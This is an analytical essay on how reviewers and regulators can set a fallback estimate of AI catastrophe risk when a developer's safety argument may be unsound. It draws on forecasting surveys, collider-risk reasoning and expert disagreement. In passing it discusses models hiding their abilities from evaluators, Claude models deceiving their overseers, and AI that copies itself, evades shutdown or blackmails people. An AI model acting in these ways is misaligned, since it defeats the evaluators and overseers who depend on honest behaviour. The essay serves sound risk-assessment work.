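Two statements from Anthropic in September 2026 seem to conflict only because they differ in scope. On September 1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". A week later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

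The rating applies to current models, while Hubinger's estimate covers whatever anyone builds in the next ten years. According to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that the technology might soon develop and improve itself.

A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year if the rate is constant. If the yearly risk instead doubled every year, it would be about 0.01% in the first year and 5% in the tenth, for the same 10% total. The first-year risk is therefore 100 times lower under the rising pattern, which fits Hubinger's worry about self-improvement much better. A reviewer who rejects the safety argument for a current model should not simply use 10%, or even 1%, as the fallback estimate.

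Hubinger's estimate of "low" risk for existing models isn't a safe replacement either. It probably rests on much of the same evidence as the company's rating, so the same flaw could affect both.

The decade estimate is high even by the standards of worried experts. Interpolating between the panel's answers for rapid progress gives about a 2.2% chance over the same decade of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, which is a much broader category than extinction. Hubinger may know things that most of the panel does not, since Anthropic's staff see models before release. But Axios also reports that critics think AI companies exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favors them, and it describes the warnings as impossible to validate. A reviewer could reasonably use Hubinger's figure to test how high the floor might go,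 without adopting it as the best estimate.

### The largest fallback a decision can tolerate

A reviewer who can't settle on a fallback can run the calculation backwards. If t is the highest tolerable risk, the floor stays below it only when:

P(X|¬A) < t / P(¬A)

The reviewer then has to judge only whether the fallback is above or below that limit, which is easier than giving it a value.

Ord and colleagues calculated how low the fallback would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider's risk to be acceptable. They counted the destruction of the earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine. The risk would then have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one safety argument in 10,000 of similar apparent quality contained a serious error, the fallback would have to be below 0.15%. They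 considered it "overly bold" to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument for it. If one argument in 1,000 were flawed, the limit would fall to 0.015%.

Measuring the limit in expected deaths avoids a dispute about attitudes to risk. Some people judge a gamble by its expected loss and others are more cautious, but on either view a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. The limit also leaves out the value of future generations, and including it would have made the limit even stricter.

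For the developer's model, the regulator tolerates a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe and the reviewer sees a 10% chance of a flaw in the safety argument, so the fallback must be below 1 in 100,000. The regulator's tolerance is similar to the one in the collider example. A catastrophe would kill more than 800 million of the world's eight billion people, so a one-in-a-million risk means more than 800 expected deaths.

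Even the lowest of the seven original fallbacks, 0.03%, is 30 times the limit. After conversion to one model and one year, the expert median for slow progress is nearly twice the limit, and the median for rapid progress is about 22 times the limit. The converted base rate is well below the limit, but it covers only extinction, so the rate for all catastrophes could still exceed the limit.

The reviewer can also ask how reliable the argument would have to be. With the converted fallback for rapid progress, 0.022%, the chance of a flaw must be below about 0.45%. Ord and colleagues illustrate how demanding that is with an influential paper on the risk from strangelets at Brookhaven, whose argument has around 30 steps. If the chance of error at each step is 1 in 10,000, the whole argument has about a 0.3% chance of being wrong and would pass, but at 1 in 1,000 per step the chance rises to about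 3% and it would fail. Few steps in an AI safety argument are as easy to check as a calculation in physics, and some depend on staff opinions about what a model can do.

### Averaging several fallbacks

A reviewer who finds several fallbacks plausible may want to average them. For fallbacks of 0.03%, 2% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is 4.0% and the geometric mean is 0.84%. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound, the lowest implied risk is 0.40% using the arithmetic mean and 0.084% using the geometric mean.

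As with base rates, the geometric mean suits noisy measurements of one quantity. If three forecasters with the same evidence answer 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the geometric mean of 1% is a sensible summary, while the arithmetic mean of 3.7% mostly reflects the highest answer. But one extremely confident forecaster can greatly lower a geometric mean. If the 0.03% in the reviewer's list became 0.0003%, the geometric mean would drop from 0.84% to 0.18%, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 4.0%.

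The arithmetic mean is the correct way to average risk estimates from rival theories. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and the risk is 1% under one and 81% under the other. In a long series of such cases, catastrophe would occur 41% of the time, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is only 9%. It is also inconsistent, because the geometric mean of the chances of avoiding catastrophe is 43%, and the two probabilities add up to only 52%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds removes this inconsistency but still gives a risk of only 17%.

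Ord and colleagues used an arithmetic mean to respond to the possibility that their own paper was mistaken. In their main example, allowing for a flawed argument raises a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. They then supposed, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the reported figure should stand:

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The result is still 100 times the reported risk. A geometric mean with the same weights would be about two in a billion, which barely reflects a 10% chance that the true figure is a thousand times higher.

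The arithmetic mean is also the better choice for the reviewer's three fallbacks. The 2% and 10% estimates apply to different futures, and with a 75% probability of rapid progress they combine to 8%. The base rate and the survey differ mainly in which evidence they treat as relevant, so choosing between them is closer to choosing between theories than to correcting measurement error. Weighting the 8% and the 0.03% base rate equally happens to give 4.0% again, whereas their geometric mean is 0.49%. A reviewer should still convert all the figures to the same scope before averaging them.

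When several people supply both numbers, averaging their floors is better than averaging their inputs. Suppose one reviewer sees a 1% chance of a flaw and has a 2% fallback, and another sees a 50% chance and has a 20% fallback. Their floors are 0.02% and 10%, with a mean of about 5%. Averaging the inputs first gives 25.5% and 11%, and a floor of only 2.8%, because it ignores that the reviewer who trusts the argument less also expects a higher risk if it fails.

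### Adding a second argument

If the floor is too high, the developer can offer another argument for the same conclusion. The collider's defenders did this for black holes. A 2008 analysis by the physicists Giddings and Mangano, as Ord and colleagues describe it, had three layers:

- Several different physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would decay rapidly.
- Cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes on earth. For those to have been harmless while the collider's were dangerous, black holes would have to shed their electric charge quickly, which probably can't happen if they don't also decay.
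- If both of these claims were wrong, a black hole would in some cases take longer to consume the earth than the planet's natural lifetime. In the other cases, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars far sooner than astronomers observe.

Each layer matters only if the ones before it fail. The last layer depends partly on the observed ages of stars, so an error in the theory of black hole decay would not undermine it.

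If the developer's second argument also has a 10% chance of being unsound, independently of the first, the lowest risk that a 10% fallback implies drops from 1% to 0.1%.

That tenfold improvement is usually too optimistic, because the fallback should rise if the second argument also fails. Suppose the reviewer's 10% fallback already assumed a 50% chance that a sound second argument existed, with almost no risk if it did. The risk if neither argument is sound must then be 20%. The second argument therefore lowers the floor from 1% to 10% × 10% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is a fivefold improvement.

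Shared assumptions reduce the benefit much more. Leaving aside the correction to the fallback, if half of each argument's chance of failing comes from one assumption that both need, the floor is 0.53% instead of 0.1%. A third argument with the same weakness lowers it only to 0.50%. However many such arguments the developer adds, the floor can't fall below the fallback multiplied by the 5% chance that the assumption is false.

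Even this may be too favorable, since a false shared assumption is often the most dangerous kind of failure. Suppose the risk is 18% if the shared assumption is false and 2% if an argument fails for some other reason. The average is still 10%, so the floor with one argument is 1%. A second argument removes nearly all the cases with a 2% risk but none of those with an 18% risk, so the floor falls only to about 0.9%.

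A review can share a weakness with the argument it checks. An error in the data in Anthropic's August report would also have misled Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw only the report. METR could catch some such errors with the internal data it had in November, though data from a model hiding its abilities would have misled METR too. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude might well spot a gap in the reasoning, but if the assessment is wrong because Claude models can deceive their overseers, a favorable review from Claude is no evidence of safety.

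## Why careful analysts choose different fallbacks

Analysts who agree on how to calculate a risk floor, and on how likely a safety argument is to be unsound, can still set very different floors because their fallbacks differ. Their fallbacks may differ because they haven't properly heard each other's reasons. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested this by paying 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk to spend eight weeks working out why. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

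### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11 people, the "skeptics" and the "concerned". Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Both groups considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. That is a much narrower event than the death of more than 10% of people.

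| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

If a safety argument has a 10% chance of being unsound, using the final medians as fallbacks gives risk floors of 0.012% and 2%, which differ by a factor of about 170.

Misunderstanding seems to explain little of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned participants. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, including video calls in which each had to summarize the other's view. In a survey at the end, both groups could state the other side's best arguments well. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring. Adversarial collaborations in other fields don't always change minds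 either. When *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether such a project had shifted their own or their opponent's beliefs, about 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't and 41% said the answer was complicated.

The participants also looked for short-term questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. The best one was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade shutdown. In a typical pair, the skeptic started at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%.

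- If METR finds these abilities, the skeptic moves to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, so the gap grows to about 30.3 points.
- If METR doesn't find them, they move to 0.196% and 19.4%, so the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.

The pair's combined forecast was a 22% chance that METR would find them. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, which is 4% to 5% smaller. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and give a reduction of 5.35%. The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing, because the concerned participant then worries less.

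Some of this was unavoidable. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The institute also asked about each question separately, so several surprises together might move people further. But the participants expected some striking events to change their estimates very little. In 2023 the median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it 10%. They forecast that if this happened, the median risk estimate would be 0.12% among skeptics and 20% among concerned participants.

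The groups were much closer on milder outcomes and longer periods. The institute asked about a set of bad outcomes in which AI causes extinction, halves the human population or pushes average well-being below 4 out of 10:

| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450.

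Agreement about the next thousand years does not help a regulator considering a model for release in 2027. The figures for the period before 2100 are more useful, because they show how much the gap between the groups depends on the choice of event. The same two groups differ about 170-fold on existential catastrophe but less than fivefold on the broader set of outcomes, which would give floors of 3.5% and 0.76%. But a shared definition would not remove all of the disagreement. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

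### Defaults and the burden of proof

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises behind such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. People can agree on definitions and, in principle, use evidence to settle factual and causal questions, but they may still disagree about moral premises.

One concerned participant noticed that skeptics tended to list the steps needed for extinction and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants listed the steps needed for survival and multiplied those. With five steps at 50% each, the first method gives a 3% risk of extinction and the second gives 97%.

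An analyst can check for this by listing both the five steps that catastrophe requires and the five that safety requires. If every step is necessary, the probabilities calculated from the two lists should add up to at least 100%, but here they add up to 6%. Either some of the steps aren't necessary, or success at one makes the others more likely. The analyst can then consider evidence about individual steps. For example, some skeptics thought extinction would require great advances in robotics, while a concerned participant replied that an AI system could act through computer networks or through people it had bribed or blackmailed.

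Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so a prediction of extinction seems to need strong support. The concerned participants thought it would be at least as surprising if humans kept surviving alongside something much more intelligent. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it had to explain why the future would differ from the past. Another reader replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, since long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong.

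Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, put the burden of proof on anyone who wants governments to restrict AI development. They therefore examine reasons forecasts might be too high and leave aside reasons they might be too low. Placing the burden there is defensible as a political principle because restrictions limit people's freedom. But a burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, and doesn't affect how likely a catastrophe is.

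The burden of proof can also fall on different people for different decisions. A government proposing to ban a technology may have to show that it is dangerous. A developer that gives a safety argument as its reason for releasing a model takes on the burden of showing that the model is safe, and if the argument fails, the developer hasn't met that burden. Evidence can't settle who should bear the burden, but analysts can state their rule for assigning it separately from their risk estimate.

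### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

Concerned participants often started from the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Skeptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and one cited fears about computers failing in the year 2000. More data can't settle which comparison is right, because any reference class can be disputed, but it can correct beliefs about each comparison. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans appeared.

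Each comparison also implies predictions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule predicting no change. On four measures of AI progress, though, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Expecting slow change worked well for most of the tournament's subjects but poorly for AI capability. An analyst whose fallback is low because they expect AI to advance slowly should therefore raise it. An analyst whose fallback is low because they expect capable AI to remain a controllable tool has less reason to, since the four measures didn't test controllability.

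### Whom to defer to

For each group, the most informative question due to be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of existential risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's would not change. If the tournament's median superforecaster came to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

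Track records don't yet show which forecasters to trust on long-term risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that anyone who used these forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because earlier research had found that specialists were worse at forecasting. But the two groups' short-range forecasts turned out to be about equally accurate, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. More of the forecasting questions will resolve in 2030.

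Until then, an analyst without a good reason to dismiss either group should give both some weight. An equal-weight average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. To get a fallback below 1%, the analyst would have to give the concerned group less than about 4.4% of the weight, which is a very confident judgment about a dispute that eight weeks of discussion did not resolve.

### Whether a failed argument is bad news

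Careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If METR found that AI models could copy themselves and evade shutdown, some concerned participants would be more worried because dangerous AI would be closer, while others would be less worried because the tests had worked in time. Ten participants thought that if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, this would indicate a higher risk of catastrophe, while eight thought it would indicate a lower risk and four thought it would make no difference.

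A safety argument might fail because the system is dangerous and the developer couldn't make a sound case, or because the reviewers were unusually thorough. The size of the update depends on how much more often arguments fail for dangerous systems than for safe ones. A 1% risk rises to about 2% if arguments fail twice as often for dangerous systems, and to about 9% if they fail ten times as often. Analysts could settle much of this dispute by collecting enough safety arguments and recording which systems later caused harm.

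Some of the disagreement may come from how people read the question. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a forecaster can consider an event's direct effect alone or everything its occurrence would reveal. For example, a new safety law might reduce the risk directly, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act. A fallback needs the second reading because the argument's failure matters mainly for what it reveals.

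Conditional estimates can also be unstable. The institute asked how high the risk would be if AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. A fallback is also a conditional estimate, so a reviewer should be wary of one produced quickly.

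### Costs that get into the probability

Many skeptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Two people with very different fallbacks can therefore support the same decision.

Analysts can mistakenly raise their estimate of a harm's probability because the harm would be so great. When the skeptics listed the best arguments for higher risk, some included the need for caution about unlikely but extremely dangerous scenarios. That is a reason to act on a small probability, but it doesn't make the probability larger. Someone who thinks restrictions on AI have serious downsides can make the opposite mistake and round a small risk down to zero.

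Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as canceling a model's release, and canceling would remove the whole risk. Canceling is then worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. An analyst who believes the risk is 0.05% but reports 1% "to be safe" has counted the size of the harm twice, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. Analysts can check for this by asking whether they would give the same estimate if they were only betting $100 on the outcome. They can't settle from evidence how bad a catastrophe would be compared with a canceled release, so they should report that judgment separately from the risk estimate.

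### The case against using any number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no existing estimate of existential risk from AI is fit to guide public policy. They see three ways to justify a probability and think all of them fail here.

Some analysts argue that past cases can't be used to estimate the risk of extinction from AI because it is too unlike anything that has happened. They also argue that there is no adequate theory to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls with size, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Analysts therefore have to rely on personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter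 of superforecasters put it close to zero.

They also argue that a forecaster's record can't justify the estimate, because it would not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never answers less than 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts for the first forecaster's score to be detectably better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

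This overstates the difficulty, because it compares scores across all events, most of which have nothing to do with the fault. Someone could look only at the events that the second forecaster put at 1%. On average these would happen 0.5% of the time, so among 3,000 of them about 15 would happen instead of 30, which is usually enough of a difference to notice. Organizers could ask 3,000 questions about unlikely events, though this would take a lot of work. The results would still not show whether the forecaster exaggerates the risk from AI in particular.

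Their most relevant point for choosing a fallback is that no model can estimate P(X|¬A), the risk if the model itself is wrong. A second model built to estimate it could also be wrong.

Their objection doesn't rule out a developer using a fallback internally, because they accept that forecasts of existential risk may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. They also favor forecasting AI milestones, which people can check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking ability.

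The position still has supporters. In September 2026, after Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quoted Narayanan and Kapoor's essay and called such figures "a hunch with a percent sign". Shendruk argues that averaging many hunches produces only another baseless number. But Shendruk also gave the deadline for Hubinger's estimate as 2030, although it covered a decade. That changes the claim, since even a hunch can have a definite scope.

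### Replies to that case

Defenders of forecasting answer that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, using words such as "negligible" that readers interpret very differently. Giving numbers also makes it easier to notice contradictions that such words might hide. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at one in a million. They also see a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if that happened. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the cyberattack scenario alone implies an extinction risk of 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate.

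They also point out that forecasts can be useful without an obvious reference class. The estimated chance on the forecasting site Metaculus that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by February 11, 2022, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. The invasion began on February 24. This is good evidence that forecasting works for wars a few weeks ahead, but weak evidence that it works for extinction decades ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works for many geopolitical events.

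A stronger reply is that the unreliability of risk estimates is no more reason to assume a low risk than a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk were high.

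The same applies when a safety argument fails. If the reviewer can't defend a fallback of 10%, the developer can't defend one of 0.001% on the same evidence. Releasing the model is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough.

### Deciding without a number

A regulator who accepts that no fallback is reliable can look for measures that make sense under every fallback anyone has seriously defended. Suppose extra monitoring would halve the risk, and its downsides are as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. It is worthwhile whenever the risk is above two in a million. The collaboration's two floors, 0.012% and 2%, are both far above that, so a skeptic and a concerned participant who took them at face value would both approve the monitoring. But suppose canceling the release would remove the whole risk, with downsides as bad as a 0.1% chance of catastrophe.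 Canceling is then justified at 2% but not at 0.012%, so the decision depends on the choice of fallback, even if the regulator refuses to state one.

The regulator can also agree on responses in advance. A rule might suspend a model's release if METR found that the model could evade shutdown, and allow the release again once the developer had repaired the safety argument. People with very different fallbacks could support such a rule, although they would probably disagree about how strict to make it.

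*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends asking experts not only for the probability of a catastrophe but also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever the evidence on either side doesn't cover is counted as ignorance. In Lohn's example, a six-sided die has three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6 and the evidence against is 2/6, which leaves 3/6 for ignorance. Someone who considers only the visible faces would put the probability at 1/3.

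Lohn shows that the collaboration's two groups could agree about the evidence for catastrophe and still reach very different probabilities. Both might put that evidence at 0.05%. If the skeptics put the evidence against catastrophe at 49.95%, their probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1%. If the concerned group puts it at only 0.15%, its probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. The groups would then disagree about the case for safety and how much is unknown. These values are hypothetical, because the institute didn't ask the participants for them. When ignorance is nearly total, small changes in such values can also change the probability a lot. Raising the concerned group's evidence against catastrophe from 0.15% to 0.25% would lower its probability from 25% to about 17%.

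This method also has problems. Lohn considers two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined certainty is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, but only 3% or 4%, depending on the formula, if they represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn acknowledges that the results can be strange and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The two questions are useful mainly for separating a fallback based on evidence from one that only reflects a lack of it.

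### Questions to ask about a fallback

A reviewer can put these questions to anyone who proposes a fallback, including a developer who proposes a very low one:

- **What event, which systems and what period does it cover?** The skeptics' median for the period before 2100 was 0.12% for one event and 7.6% for another.
- **Does it assume that the argument has failed?** An overall estimate from someone who still half believes the argument is too low.
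- **Which evidence survives, and would it look any different if the system were dangerous?** A clean test record counts for little if the model may be able to hide its abilities.
- **Which past cases does it rest on, and when did you choose them?** The choice is more trustworthy if it came before anyone looked up the rate.
- **What do you get if you start from the opposite default?** Someone who listed the steps to catastrophe should also list the steps to safety.
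- **How much more likely was this failure if the system is dangerous?** "No more likely" is a possible answer, but it needs a reason, such as a copying error.
- **Whose judgment are you relying on, and what would you do if they changed their minds?** An analyst who would ignore the change probably has other reasons and should state them.
- **Would you give the same number if much less were at stake?** If not, part of it is a judgment about costs.
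- **What could you learn in the next year that would double or halve it?** If the answer is "nothing", more testing won't help to settle the disagreement.
- **How far would it have to move to change the decision?** If no fallback that anyone defends would change it, the reviewer can stop there.
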